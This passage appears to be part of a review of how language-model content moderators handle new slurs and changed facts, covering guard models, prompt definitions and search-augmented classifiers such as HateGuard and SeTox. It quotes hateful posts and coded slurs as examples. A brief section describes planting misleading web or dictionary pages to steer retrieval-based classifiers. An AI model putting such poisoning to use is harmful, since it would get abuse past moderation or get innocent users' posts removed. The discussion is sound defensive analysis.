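Better knowledge of events wouldn't correct every error either. One meme that ProKDA missed shows two people with intellectual disabilities in a kitchen, with a caption about "vegetable soup". The insult depends on an old meaning of "vegetable", and the model failed to connect the word with the people in the picture.

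### What developers of guard models warn about

In its documentation for *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Meta cautions that some categories, such as defamation, intellectual property and elections, may require up-to-date factual knowledge. Meta recommends more complex systems where these categories are especially important, but considers Llama Guard 3 a good baseline for general use.

The caution follows from definitions such as that of defamation, which covers statements that are "verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation". Applying this definition requires knowing whether the statement is false and whether the person is alive. A damaging falsehood no longer meets the definition once its subject has died, so a death can change the label in the opposite direction from the joke about Orrell.

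Llama Guard 3's elections category covers incorrect information about electoral systems and processes, including the time, place and manner of voting. The wording of a claim doesn't show whether a polling date is wrong. It's debatable whether the definition covers a false claim that a candidate has withdrawn, because that concerns who is standing rather than how people vote. The facts can also change before a model comes out. Meta released Llama 3.1, on which Llama Guard 3 is built, on July 23, 2024, two days after Joe Biden withdrew from the US presidential race.

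Meta reports an F1 of 0.939 and a false-positive rate of 4.0% for Llama Guard 3 on its own English test of chatbot replies. These figures combine all the categories, so performance on defamation or elections could still be poor. In a separate test involving chatbots that use web search, the false-positive rate was 17.4%. Such a chatbot may state a new polling date that contradicts what the guard model learned in training. But Meta doesn't break down the false alarms, so they may have other causes.

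Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, has the same problem in principle. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still lists defamation and elections among the model's categories, and NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* (2025) defines the elections category the same way. According to *llama guard 4 12b:free* (2025) from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, the model's knowledge ends in August 2024, so the model was about eight months out of date when it was released.

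Users of commercial models can't assume that a changed verdict reflects updated facts. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) submitted the same Wikipedia texts to several commercial systems every two weeks. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more often to repeat texts about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing texts about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill on the subject. Dai and colleagues suggest that current events may have contributed, but a change in company policy could produce the same pattern without any update to the model's factual knowledge.

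## Putting new terms and policies in the prompt

A developer can give a language model new information without retraining it by writing that information into the prompt. If a new insult appears on Monday, a moderator can add a line that defines it, and the classifier can use the definition on Tuesday's posts. The model's weights don't change, so the classifier has the definition only while the line is in the prompt.

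The added text may define a word, state a fact or change a rule. A note that the government has outlawed the Northern Guard would correct the verdict on the post that praises the group. Adding a group to the platform's list of protected groups changes a rule. In each case, someone has to notice the change, write it down and remove the text when it goes out of date.

### How HateGuard updates its prompt

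*Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents HateGuard, a system that automates much of this work and is designed for the waves of hate that follow major events. For example, hateful hashtags about Asian people peaked in February and March 2020, and those about masks peaked between June and October. Collecting and labelling enough posts to retrain a classifier usually takes months, by which time a wave may have passed.

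HateGuard starts from a few hateful tweets that moderators find early in a wave. It uses the program KeyBERT to pick out the words that best represent each tweet, then checks whether they are new by looking them up in WordNet, a large database of English words. It adds the new insults and targets to its prompt. From ten early tweets about masks, it found the target "antimaskers" and the terms "maskhole" and "maskoff". It also adds words from the posts it flags, and by the end of the build-up to the mask wave it had 39 targets and terms.

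This procedure suits newly coined words, but if it only checks whether WordNet contains a word, HateGuard will probably ignore "gammon", which has long been in dictionaries as a kind of meat. If HateGuard wrongly flags a harmless post, it may also add a harmless word from that post to its lists, and that word may then cause more false alarms.

The model next answers a fixed series of questions about each post, and each answer feeds into later ones. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through intermediate steps before giving a verdict. The table shows this process for two tweets from the paper. One compares people who refuse masks to drunk drivers who kill Canadians. The other jokes that a synagogue should use teenagers as hand-sanitiser dispensers because nobody wants them around.

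| Question | Tweet about people who refuse masks | Tweet about teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Does it mention a group? | Yes, anti-maskers | Yes, an age group and a religion |
| Does it contain insulting language? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the language aimed at the group? | Yes | Yes, at teenagers |
| Does it incite hate against the group? | Yes | No, it only belittles them |
| Verdict | Hateful | Not hateful |

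Parallel questions cover attacks on named individuals. Both verdicts matched the human labels. The updated list matters most for the questions at the top of the table. If the model didn't count anti-maskers as a group, it would have no target for the insults, and the later questions would lead to a harmless verdict. The question about incitement prevents a false alarm about the teenagers.

### Results on three waves of hate

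The team collected tweets about COVID-19, the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. After they removed retweets, tweets in other languages and tweets with no real text, 31,549 remained. Crowd workers labelled 4,000 of these, and two researchers checked the labels. The labelled set had 1,647 hateful tweets and 2,353 harmless ones. Four commercial moderation tools, including Perspective API, caught only 15% to 31% of the hateful tweets.

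HateGuard, running on GPT-4, did much better than two classifiers based on older language models. The table shows detection rates by quarter, with the three years pooled. Those two classifiers ran unmodified in the first quarter, and the team then trained them further on labelled tweets from earlier quarters.

| Classifier | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
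| HateGuard | 94% | 93% | 93% | 92% |
| BERT | 34% | 71% | 79% | 80% |
| Tweet-NLP | 23% | 77% | 80% | 80% |

One quarter's worth of labelled tweets closed most of the gap. HateGuard's advantage is therefore greatest early in a wave, when a platform has few examples. Its accuracy stayed between 0.90 and 0.99 for every wave in every quarter.

These figures don't show whether the updated lists or the questions were responsible, because Vishwamitra and colleagues never tested either one alone. The closest comparison is with a plain prompt that asked the same model, GPT-4, to judge each tweet without the lists or the questions.

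| Wave | Precision, plain prompt | Precision, HateGuard | Detection rate, plain prompt | Detection rate, HateGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people, 2020 | 69% | 94% | 88% | 94% |
| Asian people, 2020 | 82% | 95% | 96% | 94% |
| Masks, 2020 | 74% | 96% | 80% | 93% |
| Vaccines, 2020 | 73% | 94% | 90% | 93% |
| US Capitol, 2021 | 75% | 92% | 90% | 92% |
| Ukraine, 2022 | 79% | 95% | 93% | 94% |

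GPT-4 seems to have recognised most new insults without the lists, since the plain prompt caught at least 88% of hateful tweets in every wave except the one about masks. Most of HateGuard's gain came from fewer false alarms, as one would expect from asking GPT-4 whether an insult is aimed at a group. The lists may have helped in the mask wave, where both the insults and the target were new and the detection rate rose by 13 percentage points.

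The questions also had the advantage of closely following the human labellers' instructions, which listed anti-maskers and anti-vaxxers among the possible identities. The plain prompt lacked this guidance, so some of HateGuard's gain probably comes from stating the rules rather than from step-by-step reasoning. This isn't a flaw in the method, since a platform would naturally give a classifier its own rules.

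Most of the tweets may also predate GPT-4's training cutoff. The paper doesn't give the version of GPT-4 or its cutoff. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the cutoff for the original GPT-4. With that version, all the pandemic tweets and most of the Capitol tweets predate the cutoff, and only the wave about Ukraine is new to the model. A later version, released in November 2023, has a cutoff of April 2023, after all three waves.

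If the invasion was new to GPT-4, the plain prompt's 93% detection rate on that wave is good evidence that the model inferred hostility from context. But the team found these tweets through hashtags such as "#KillPutin", and people who use such hashtags tend to be open about their hostility, so coded terms would be a harder test.

### Changing the written policy

A written policy lets a platform change its rules as well as its vocabulary. *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) tests a classifier that looks up the relevant parts of a hate speech policy before judging a post. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages and gives them to a language model. This classifier searches only the platform's own policy, so it doesn't retrieve news about the world. All four authors work for Contextual AI, which makes the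 classifier.

They first used HateCheck, a set of short test sentences about seven groups, including Muslims and disabled people. They then put Trump voters, homeless people and furries (a subculture whose members identify with animal characters) into the same sentence templates. They added these three groups to their own classifier's policy and left the competing systems unchanged. The table shows F1 on hateful cases. "Hate only" means that a system's other harm categories, such as harassment, didn't count.

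| System | Original groups | Added groups |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual AI | 0.988 | 0.972 |
| OpenAI moderation API, all categories | 0.925 | 0.968 |
| OpenAI moderation API, hate only | 0.996 | 0.923 |
| Llama Guard 3, all categories | 0.936 | 0.597 |
| Llama Guard 3, hate only | 0.887 | 0.420 |
| Perspective API, all categories | 0.864 | 0.771 |
| Perspective API, hate only | 0.851 | 0.143 |

Llama Guard 3 may have scored low on the added groups because it correctly applied its standard policy, which doesn't protect Trump voters, for example. The low scores therefore don't show that it misunderstood the sentences. Llama Guard accepts a custom policy in its prompt, so a fairer test would have added the new groups there too.

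Without any update, OpenAI's API did almost as well as Contextual AI's classifier, but only with all its categories switched on. It probably treated many of the sentences as harassment, which doesn't depend on a list of protected groups. With all categories on, it also wrongly flagged between about 50 and 70 of the 318 harmless sentences about the added groups, judging by the published scores, compared with 29 for Contextual AI's classifier.

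The team also removed one group at a time from the policy. Contextual AI's classifier then allowed at least 97% of the sentences about that group, including those it should previously have flagged. But the edits also affected other groups. Removing furries lowered its detection rate for attacks on Trump voters from 94% to 86% and raised its false-positive rate for sentences about those voters from 15% to 25%. Removing homeless people from the policy lowered the detection rate for attacks on Trump voters to 85%. Willats and colleagues suspect that overlapping wording in the policy caused these changes, but they didn't test this. A platform that changes one line should therefore retest the classifier on groups that the line doesn't mention.

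The experiment shows that a classifier can follow a new rule about familiar words. The sentences contain no new slang, and the model's training data surely included both the insults and mentions of Trump voters.

### Guard models that accept any policy

Some guard models are trained to apply whatever policy a developer supplies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the organisation ROOST, calls this "bring-your-own-policy".

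OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) measured how often the models applied several policies to a text without a mistake. The larger version did so for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from and 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. Training a model to follow policies helps, but OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard working from a written policy alone.

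The report shows that the models' memory for facts is unreliable, though it doesn't test new terms. Without web access, the larger model answered 14.2% of the short factual questions in a test called SimpleQA correctly and 82.2% incorrectly. These questions are difficult and unrelated to moderation, but a model also has to rely on memory when a policy bans praise for "outlawed groups" without including an up-to-date list of them.

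The closest 2026 test of unfamiliar terms is *SafePyramid*, by Zhang, He and colleagues (2026). They wrote 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots and gave each one three policies of increasing difficulty. The simplest policy contains rules that a model can check one by one. The next adds exceptions and conditions, so one rule can cancel or tighten another. The hardest keeps this structure but states its rules using invented concepts that the policy itself defines, so a model can't rely on familiar categories of harm.

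Of the ten general models and five guard models tested, GPT-5.5 did best. It identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases at the simplest level, 35.3% at the next level and 12.9% with invented concepts.

This scoring is strict, because the policies average about 21 rules and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If mistakes on different rules were independent, a model that judged 97% of rules correctly would get only about 53% of complete answers right. On the same assumption, a score of 12.9% means the model judged a little over 90% of rules correctly. It handled most of the invented concepts, but made about twice as many mistakes per rule as it did on policies with the same structure in ordinary terms. The rewritten policies may also be harder to read, which could explain some of the extra mistakes.

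*SafePyramid* puts the unfamiliar terms in the policy and uses ordinary language in the conversations, the reverse of what happens with new slang. The test shows that models have trouble applying definitions of things they haven't seen before, but it doesn't measure whether a definition helps them understand a strange word in a post. Models released since June 2026 may do better.

How a developer lays out the policies may matter too. The prompt for *AdaGuard* (2026), a guard model, lists numbered policies and has the model check the text against each one independently. This should keep the model from mixing up unrelated rules. But because each policy is checked independently, an exception should go in the same numbered policy as the rule it modifies, or the model may not apply it.

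### Why a definition can raise false positives

As in the "kettles" example, defining a word's harmful sense also makes the classifier more likely to assume that sense when the word is used harmlessly. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) describes how extremists use "abdul", an ordinary Muslim name, as a coded term for Muslims, and recommends that platforms add such terms to their moderation systems. If the prompt says only that "abdul" is a slur, a classifier may flag posts about people called Abdul. A safer entry would give both senses, say that its use as a name is far more common, and describe how the hostile use differs.

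When the prompt contains a long list of terms, a model may also report some that aren't in the text. *From Utterances to Networks* put a whole glossary of slang into the prompt and asked which of its terms a Reddit comment used, then checked every answer against the comment and discarded those that didn't match. This check is an easy way to remove invented matches, but it doesn't remove words that the comment uses in their harmless sense.

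This approach also needs a source of definitions. *Explain the Flag* (2026) collected words that an online dictionary marks as derogatory or offensive, and all their definitions. The researchers would have preferred to review every word by hand, but they had Claude Sonnet 3.7 remove those with no real derogatory use. Collecting definitions this way is quick, but dictionaries often lack slang senses, as Wiktionary did for many terms in the Discord study.

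General definitions of hate speech can also make a model flag too much. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, gave three small models definitions with different amounts of detail. On HateCheck, any definition made Llama 3 miss fewer hateful sentences but flag more harmless ones. Its macro F1 fell from 0.848 with no definition to 0.767 with the one HateCheck's creators used. Mistral, another open model, responded in the opposite way and raised fewer false alarms, so a developer can't tell in advance whether a definition will make a given model flag more or less.

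An explicit exception can reduce false alarms. Some HateCheck sentences look hateful but aren't, such as those that quote hate speech to condemn it. Without a definition in the prompt, Mistral misclassified 34.8% of these misleading sentences. Adding a definition that excluded attacks on someone's personality or opinions lowered this to 23.3%, but errors on two kinds of hateful sentence, including those with disguised spelling, rose from about 20% to 29%. A clause about implicit hate worked better overall, lowering the error rate on the misleading sentences to 28.4% and slightly reducing errors on both kinds of hateful sentence.

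Melis and colleagues tested small models that are now old, and they defined hate speech rather than individual terms. Their results are a reason to measure both kinds of error after every prompt change, but they don't show how large the effect would be in a current model.

### Definitions and reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are hard to classify because hostile and friendly uses can have the same wording. Chance and Chang tested four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) on their 300 posts, with Perspective API for comparison. Annotators had judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses.

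The systems agreed poorly with the annotators, with Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, ranging from −0.10 to 0.30. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Systems built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than the others.

Six of the systems also ran with added guidance. Five received definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, and the sixth, ShieldGemma, received a policy with an added statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. F1 on reclaimed uses rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but it fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. Even with definitions, only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate than a system that labelled every post as reclaimed.

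ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 with the new statement, but it had mostly become more lenient rather than better at telling reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. The statement lowered the average probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For one of the three slurs, the two reductions were almost equal. Leniency raised the F1 because most of the posts were reclaimed uses, and a system that labelled every post as reclaimed would have an F1 of about 0.74. The danger of this leniency is missed abuse rather than false alarms.

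The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their verdicts. In explanations of reclaimed uses, words such as "identity" and "pride" became common for all three slurs and replaced more specific remarks about affection or playfulness. The new prompt's word "reclamatory" became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a use was derogatory. An explanation that repeats the policy is therefore weak evidence that the model applied it. OpenAI similarly warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning may contain invented content that doesn't reflect the policy it received.

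Chance and Chang conclude that definitions in a prompt can't provide the contextual judgement that reclaimed slurs require. HateGuard's results seem to conflict with this, since a model given clear criteria made few mistakes. But a reader can usually answer HateGuard's questions from the tweet alone, whereas whether a slur is friendly often depends on who wrote it, which a definition of the word doesn't include.

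The prompt with definitions also told the models to assume, as the annotators had, that the post's author belonged to the targeted group, but the plain prompt didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this information about the author, which would make the definitions even less useful than they appear. On the other hand, the team tried only one set of definitions, and most of the models were small and all are now old. The team acknowledges that examples from the communities or retrieved information might work better. A strong current model might still use definitions well, particularly for terms whose meaning is clear from the post.

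For reclaimed slurs, information about the author or the community would probably help more than a longer definition. A platform that knows a post came from a forum for gay men could say so in the prompt. That would not prove the slur was used in a reclaimed sense, because members of a group also insult one another and outsiders can join its forums.

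## Looking up unfamiliar terms before judging

A definition in the prompt only helps once someone has noticed a new term and defined it. A search-augmented classifier is meant to work without that person. When it can't interpret a term, it looks the term up in an outside source, such as a search engine, and then judges the post with the results added to its input. Search could also supply changed facts, such as the ban on the Northern Guard.

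### Four steps and how they fail

The classifier first has to notice a doubtful term, which is hardest when an old word has a new sense. SeTox, built by Cui and colleagues, lets the model decide, with instructions to search for terms that are unclear or oddly used. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) uses a score instead. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rates each post, and the system consults Wikipedia only if the rating falls between two thresholds. This saves searches on easy posts, but a post that the model confidently misreads never triggers a search, as when it mistakes "cheese pizza" for food.

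Outdated facts are even easier to overlook. Every word in "So proud of the Northern Guard lads today" is familiar, so a classifier that only looks up unfamiliar words would judge the post from what it learned in training. To know that it should look up the group, it would have to recognize that the verdict depends on the group's legal status, and none of the studies in this section tests whether classifiers can do this.

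The next step is to form a query. SeTox searches for the suspicious term on its own. Its query included the right term in 90.9% of cases and matched it exactly in 74.7%. Chinese has no spaces between words, which makes the term harder to pick out. In one failure, the model cut a two-character swear word in half and searched for the second character together with the next word.

A query that contains only the term also discards the context. A search for "gammon" may return mostly recipes. Adding "insult" to the query would bring up the hostile sense, even when the post is about dinner. The classifier could search for the whole post instead, but few web pages will match a sentence that someone has just written.

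The text a model looks up can disturb its judgement even when that text is harmless. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) added five related Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful chatbot requests. Five models used as guards changed their verdicts on 10.9% of the requests on average, and 72% of the changes turned a right verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 did worst, changing 24% of its verdicts, about 90% of them for the worse, so the passages made it miss more than a fifth of the harmful requests. Adding just one passage was enough to cause most of the damage. Neither more reasoning nor a prompt adapted to the added text helped much.

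Those passages were not chosen to explain anything, and the models weren't trained to use search results, so a purpose-built system may do better. But developers can't assume that an existing guard model will stay as accurate once they give it search results.

Finally, the model has to judge the post, and it can get this wrong even with the right definition. SeTox recognised "little fairy" as a derogatory term in one test sentence but passed the sentence because of the playful words around it. In another, it correctly decoded "calcium tablets" as gay films but passed the post because, unlike the researchers' standard, it didn't treat sharing such films as illegal. Searching for the term wouldn't correct the second error, because the model already had the right meaning and was missing the researchers' rule about sharing the films.

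### How Cui and colleagues built and tested SeTox

To build SeTox, Cui and colleagues first compiled a list of harmful terms. They collected candidates from Chinese slang websites, earlier data sets and comments on Weibo, then looked each one up on Google. Qwen3-Max, a Chinese large language model, used the top nine results to classify whether the term had a harmful use. Harmful uses include insults, sexual content, crime, immoral behaviour and politically sensitive topics. After two rounds of human review, 974 terms remained. Qwen3-Max also wrote an example sentence for each.

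The team then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,595 sentences, of which 484 contained harmful terms from the list, 511 contained harmless neologisms and 600 contained no neologism. For sentences with neologisms, the training data included a search query, the results and Qwen3-Max's explanation of the verdict, based on those results. The test set has 490 harmful sentences. Since 484 and 490 add up to 974, the harmful terms in training and testing apparently don't overlap, so SeTox can't have memorised the test terms during fine-tuning.

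The team counted a term as known if annotators judged that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could explain it. The published rates imply that 254 of the harmful test sentences contain known terms and 236 contain unknown ones. The table shows detection rates. Only the full version of SeTox could search.

| System | Known terms | Unknown terms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the base model | 71.3% | 52.4% |
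| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.1% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 92.1% | 91.5% |
| SeTox, trained and run without search | 90.7% | 85.2% |
| SeTox | 91.7% | 94.1% |

SeTox's scores imply that it wrongly flagged only 2 of the 134 harmless sentences, so it did not achieve this by flagging everything. In one harmless sentence, it found the insulting sense of "Android" but still recognised that the word was used harmlessly. Annotators checked 100 of its answers and judged 92% of the verdicts and explanations faithful to the meaning of the term. Llama Guard 3 labelled only 25.0% of the test sentences correctly, slightly more than the 21.5% it would have scored by approving every sentence.

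"Spring mountain philosophy" comes from a Chinese television gala in February 2024 and mocks people who scheme against the common interest. The base model, which has a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, gave the phrase a false meaning and misjudged a sentence containing it. SeTox looked the phrase up and flagged the sentence.

SeTox's lead over Gemini is small, however: it labelled 587 of the 624 sentences correctly, and Gemini labelled 580. SeTox's accuracy varied by about the same amount over three runs, from 93.4% to 94.6%. Gemini had no search or special training for the task. A newer model may therefore do about as well as an older one with search on terms already documented on the web, although a model of SeTox's size should be much cheaper to run on every post.

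### How much of the gain came from search

On unknown terms, SeTox's detection rate was 42 percentage points higher than the base model's. About 33 of those points came from training alone, since the version without search already reached 85.2%. At face value, this supports contextual inference, because the model seems to have learned to recognise harmful uses of terms it couldn't define, and search caught only some of the remaining cases.

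The results on known terms make that less certain. Training alone reduced the share of missed sentences from 28.8% to 9.3% on known terms and from 47.6% to 14.8% on unknown ones, a cut of about two-thirds in both groups. If training had mainly taught the model to infer missing meanings, it should have helped more with unknown terms than with known ones. The base model could already explain the known terms, so training must have helped with those in some other way. It probably taught the model which meanings count as harmful. The list includes a phrase for cheating on a partner, which a general model might understand but not flag. The instructions may also have helped, because SeTox's prompt included a warning about internet slang and the base model's did not.

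Search had the more selective effect, reducing misses on unknown terms from about 35 sentences to 14 while hardly changing misses on known terms. This is what we would expect if search supplied definitions that the model lacked.

Cui and colleagues also found that when the model inferred a harmful meaning without search, its explanation was usually wrong. One test sentence contains a phrase that literally means "ice deep underground" and sounds like the Chinese for "mentally ill". The model correctly flagged the sentence, but its explanation was that the phrase belittled someone for being emotionally cold.

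The same sentence suggests a less favourable explanation for the 85.2%. It opens with "this move is really", as does a sample sentence in the prompt that Qwen3-Max followed when it wrote the examples. If many of the harmful sentences share such openings, a fine-tuned model could learn to recognise Qwen3-Max's style instead of the insult. A test on sentences written by people could rule this out.

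The model without search may also have learned to flag unusual words in general. The 511 harmless neologisms in the training data should have made this less likely, but the paper doesn't give a false-positive rate for this version, and readers can't calculate it from the detection figures alone. An 85% detection rate would be good evidence of inference if the model had wrongly flagged 2 of the 134 harmless sentences, but poor evidence if it had flagged 40.

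### Why the test favours search

The team kept a term only if the first page of Google results showed its harmful sense. SeTox then searched Google for the same terms, so the right query was almost certain to find that sense. The criterion is sensible in that it avoids treating a word as an insult because a few people once used it that way. But it excludes the terms that would be hardest for a search-augmented classifier, such as those that have spread only within a private group. The 94.1% is best read as the detection rate for harmful terms that the web already explains.

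The example sentences also put contextual inference at a disadvantage. The prompt instructed Qwen3-Max to express the harm only through the term itself, without other offensive words or a hostile tone. Real posts usually contain more clues. Some clues remained because Qwen3-Max did not always follow this instruction, as in "an Android person like you".

In the table, "unknown" means unknown to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not necessarily to the other models. The larger Qwen models did noticeably worse on the unknown terms, perhaps because they learned from similar data. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did about equally well on known and unknown terms, so the split shows little about which terms those models know. It also doesn't separate new terms from old ones that a small model never learned. A fairer comparison would give every model the same search results and sort the terms by when they appeared.

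### Web results compared with a model's own interpretation

Some harmful posts contain no unfamiliar words, so a search adds little. In *Improving Covert Toxicity Detection by Retrieving and Generating References*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of background text for such posts. One was a passage made from the top five Google results for the whole post. The other was an interpretation by GPT-3.5, which they asked to extract everything the post implied. GPT-3.5 then judged the post with this background text in its prompt.

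In one post, the writer jokes that "that fake fearless girl statue funded by wall street bankers" will stay up. The web results connected the statue with feminism, and the model's verdict was unclear. The model's own interpretation was that the post dismissed the statue as a marketing ploy by bankers. With that interpretation in the prompt, the model classified the post as hateful, which matched the label.

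On the Implicit Hate Corpus, a collection of posts that express hate indirectly, the F1 on hateful posts was 0.593 without background and 0.615 with the model's interpretation. Lee and colleagues report that web results also helped, but 2.1% less than interpretations. The score with web results was therefore about 0.594 if they mean percentage points, or 0.602 if they mean a relative difference, a gain of at most about 0.01 over no background. On a second set of posts with emoji, the interpretations made almost no difference (0.873 and 0.875).

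A model's interpretation of a post can help by making an implication explicit before the model decides, but it can't supply a fact or definition the model lacks. The Implicit Hate Corpus dates from 2021, so GPT-3.5 probably knew most of what its posts refer to, and the difficulty lay in irony and insinuation. The result therefore can't be applied to new slang, where an interpretation could state a wrong guess confidently. It does suggest that a classifier should search only when it lacks information, not for every post it finds difficult.

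The prompt may also lead the model towards a hateful reading, because it assumes that the post implies something. The team's closest check used only posts labelled as hateful, so it can't show how often an interpretation makes a harmless post look bad.

### Searching a stored collection

Other systems search a collection that their developers assembled in advance. This is faster and safer than searching the open web, but the collection has its own cutoff date and someone has to update it.

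*RAG and Recall* (Mnassri, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) describes HS-RAG, which searches labelled posts in English, French and Arabic, along with 1,093 Wikipedia documents, for the entries most similar to a new post. It gives these to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The table shows F1 averaged over the hateful and harmless classes, weighted by class size.

| System | English | French | Arabic |
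|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, untrained | 0.640 | 0.598 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 0.765 | 0.806 | 0.939 |
| HS-RAG | 0.692 | 0.762 | 0.892 |
| HS-RAG with stored verdicts | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.910 |

HS-RAG's gain over the untrained model probably overstates the value of retrieval. For that baseline, the team added a classification layer without training it and gave the model no prompt, so its classifications may have been close to arbitrary. HS-RAG received written instructions as well as retrieved text, but the team didn't compare it with Llama 3 given the same instructions and no retrieved text.

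The Arabic scores look excellent only because very few of the Arabic test posts were hateful. On the hateful posts, the fine-tuned model had an F1 of 0, since it labelled almost everything harmless. HS-RAG reached 0.18, or 0.23 with stored verdicts, which is still close to useless for moderation.

*Enhancing LLM-based Hatred and Toxicity Detection with Meta-Toxic Knowledge Graph*, by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), stores short statements instead of whole posts. A language model explained why labelled posts were toxic and reduced each explanation to statements of the form "subject, relation, object", such as "white lives matter, is against, black lives matter". The merged statements from three data sets formed a network of 51,917 items and 86,350 links. Annotators checked 100 statements from each data set and accepted 82% to 89% of them.

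To judge a post, the system, MetaTox, picks out the people, groups and ideas it mentions and finds the closest matches in the network. It then follows the shortest paths between them, keeps the statements most similar to the post and adds these to the prompt. Because the statements are short, they should distract the model less than whole posts do. In one case, a post about shooting a random person contained figures on race, and plain retrieval returned other posts full of percentages. The model treated the original post as a remark about statistics and let it through.

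The table compares Qwen2.5-14B alone, Qwen2.5-14B with the two most similar stored posts, and Qwen2.5-14B with MetaTox. The stored material came from a different data set than the test posts. The false-positive rates are published, and the detection rates are calculated from them and the published accuracy and F1.

| Test set | Added information | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
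| HateXplain | None | 97% | 67% |
| HateXplain | Similar posts | 96% | 64% |
| HateXplain | MetaTox | 77% | 32% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | None | 90% | 48% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Similar posts | 74% | 43% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | MetaTox | 49% | 12% |

MetaTox raised accuracy on both sets, from 71% to 73% and from 66% to 73%. Zhao and colleagues emphasise the large drop in false alarms. But the detection rate also fell sharply, and on the Implicit Hate Corpus the system missed about half of the toxic posts. Some of that fall probably comes from the instructions, which say that a post is more likely to be harmless if it doesn't match a stored statement. This rule is wrong for a new insult, because the network can't contain a statement about it yet.

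A fine-tuned BERT classifier beat MetaTox when the training and test posts came from the same data set (78% accuracy against 73% on HateXplain). When BERT was trained on a different data set, its accuracy fell to 57% on HateXplain and 40% on the Implicit Hate Corpus, while MetaTox's barely changed. Retrieval therefore seems to work better on unfamiliar material than fixed word associations do. However, the unfamiliar material came from another source, not from a later period.

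The Wikipedia system of Gajewska and colleagues improved detection without raising many false alarms. On 600 short statements about six groups, it caught 75% of the hateful ones, compared with 42% to 59% for ordinary prompts to the same model, and its published scores imply that it passed about 97% of the harmless ones. It uses Wikipedia for historical background, such as what a wish to return to "how things were in the South before" means for Black Americans. A second copy of the model receives the article and judges the post from the targeted group's point of view, so the gain reflects both the background knowledge and the second opinion. This kind of history changes slowly, and the test doesn't include recent events.

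### Terms that nobody has documented yet

A search engine can only return what someone has published. Urban Dictionary added an entry for "maskhole" about seven weeks after the earliest tweet on record. Slang from closed groups may take much longer to appear, or may never appear. In the Discord study, outside sources greatly improved the students' interpretations, but the students still could not work out some of the terms.

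When no definition is available, a classifier can look for other uses of the term. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content*, have language models define Chinese buzzwords from posts that contain them, and propose a method for making the definitions more accurate. A platform is well placed to do this because its own archive includes posts from the last few minutes, which a search engine may not have indexed. The work on Incels vocabulary, where ten posts helped far more than one, also suggests that this approach could work. But a new insult may not appear in ten posts on its first day, and more posts won't help if they all use the term as ambiguously as the first.

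The developer must also decide how the classifier should treat a search that finds nothing. MetaTox treats it as a sign that the post is harmless, which would make new insults more likely to get through. Treating it as a sign of harm would penalise typing errors, nicknames and private jokes, which are also absent from the web. It is safer to estimate the likelihood of harm from the context alone and, if the context looks hostile, to send the post to a human reviewer.

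### Misleading pages

Anyone can write an entry in an online slang dictionary. People who use a coded term could publish a harmless definition of it, or define their opponents' favourite word as a slur so that a classifier removes their opponents' posts. She and colleagues cite research in which attackers planted documents that a retrieval system picked up, which steered the model's answers. None of the moderation studies here tested planted pages, so it isn't clear how easily such pages would cause errors in a system such as SeTox.

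Even a page written in good faith may be out of date, and its date helps only if the classifier also receives the date of the post. For a disputed fact, such as whether a candidate has withdrawn, the first search result may be the false rumour that the classifier is supposed to catch. An official list of outlawed groups or candidates, where one exists, would be a better source than a general search.

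### Delay and cost

Each search takes time and gives the model more text to read. The delay matters because posts get much of their attention early. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) measures the benefit of moderation by how much engagement with hateful tweets it would prevent if it came shortly after posting. By that measure, a correct verdict has little benefit once most people have seen the post. A platform could hold doubtful posts until the search is finished, but this would also delay harmless posts that contain unusual words.

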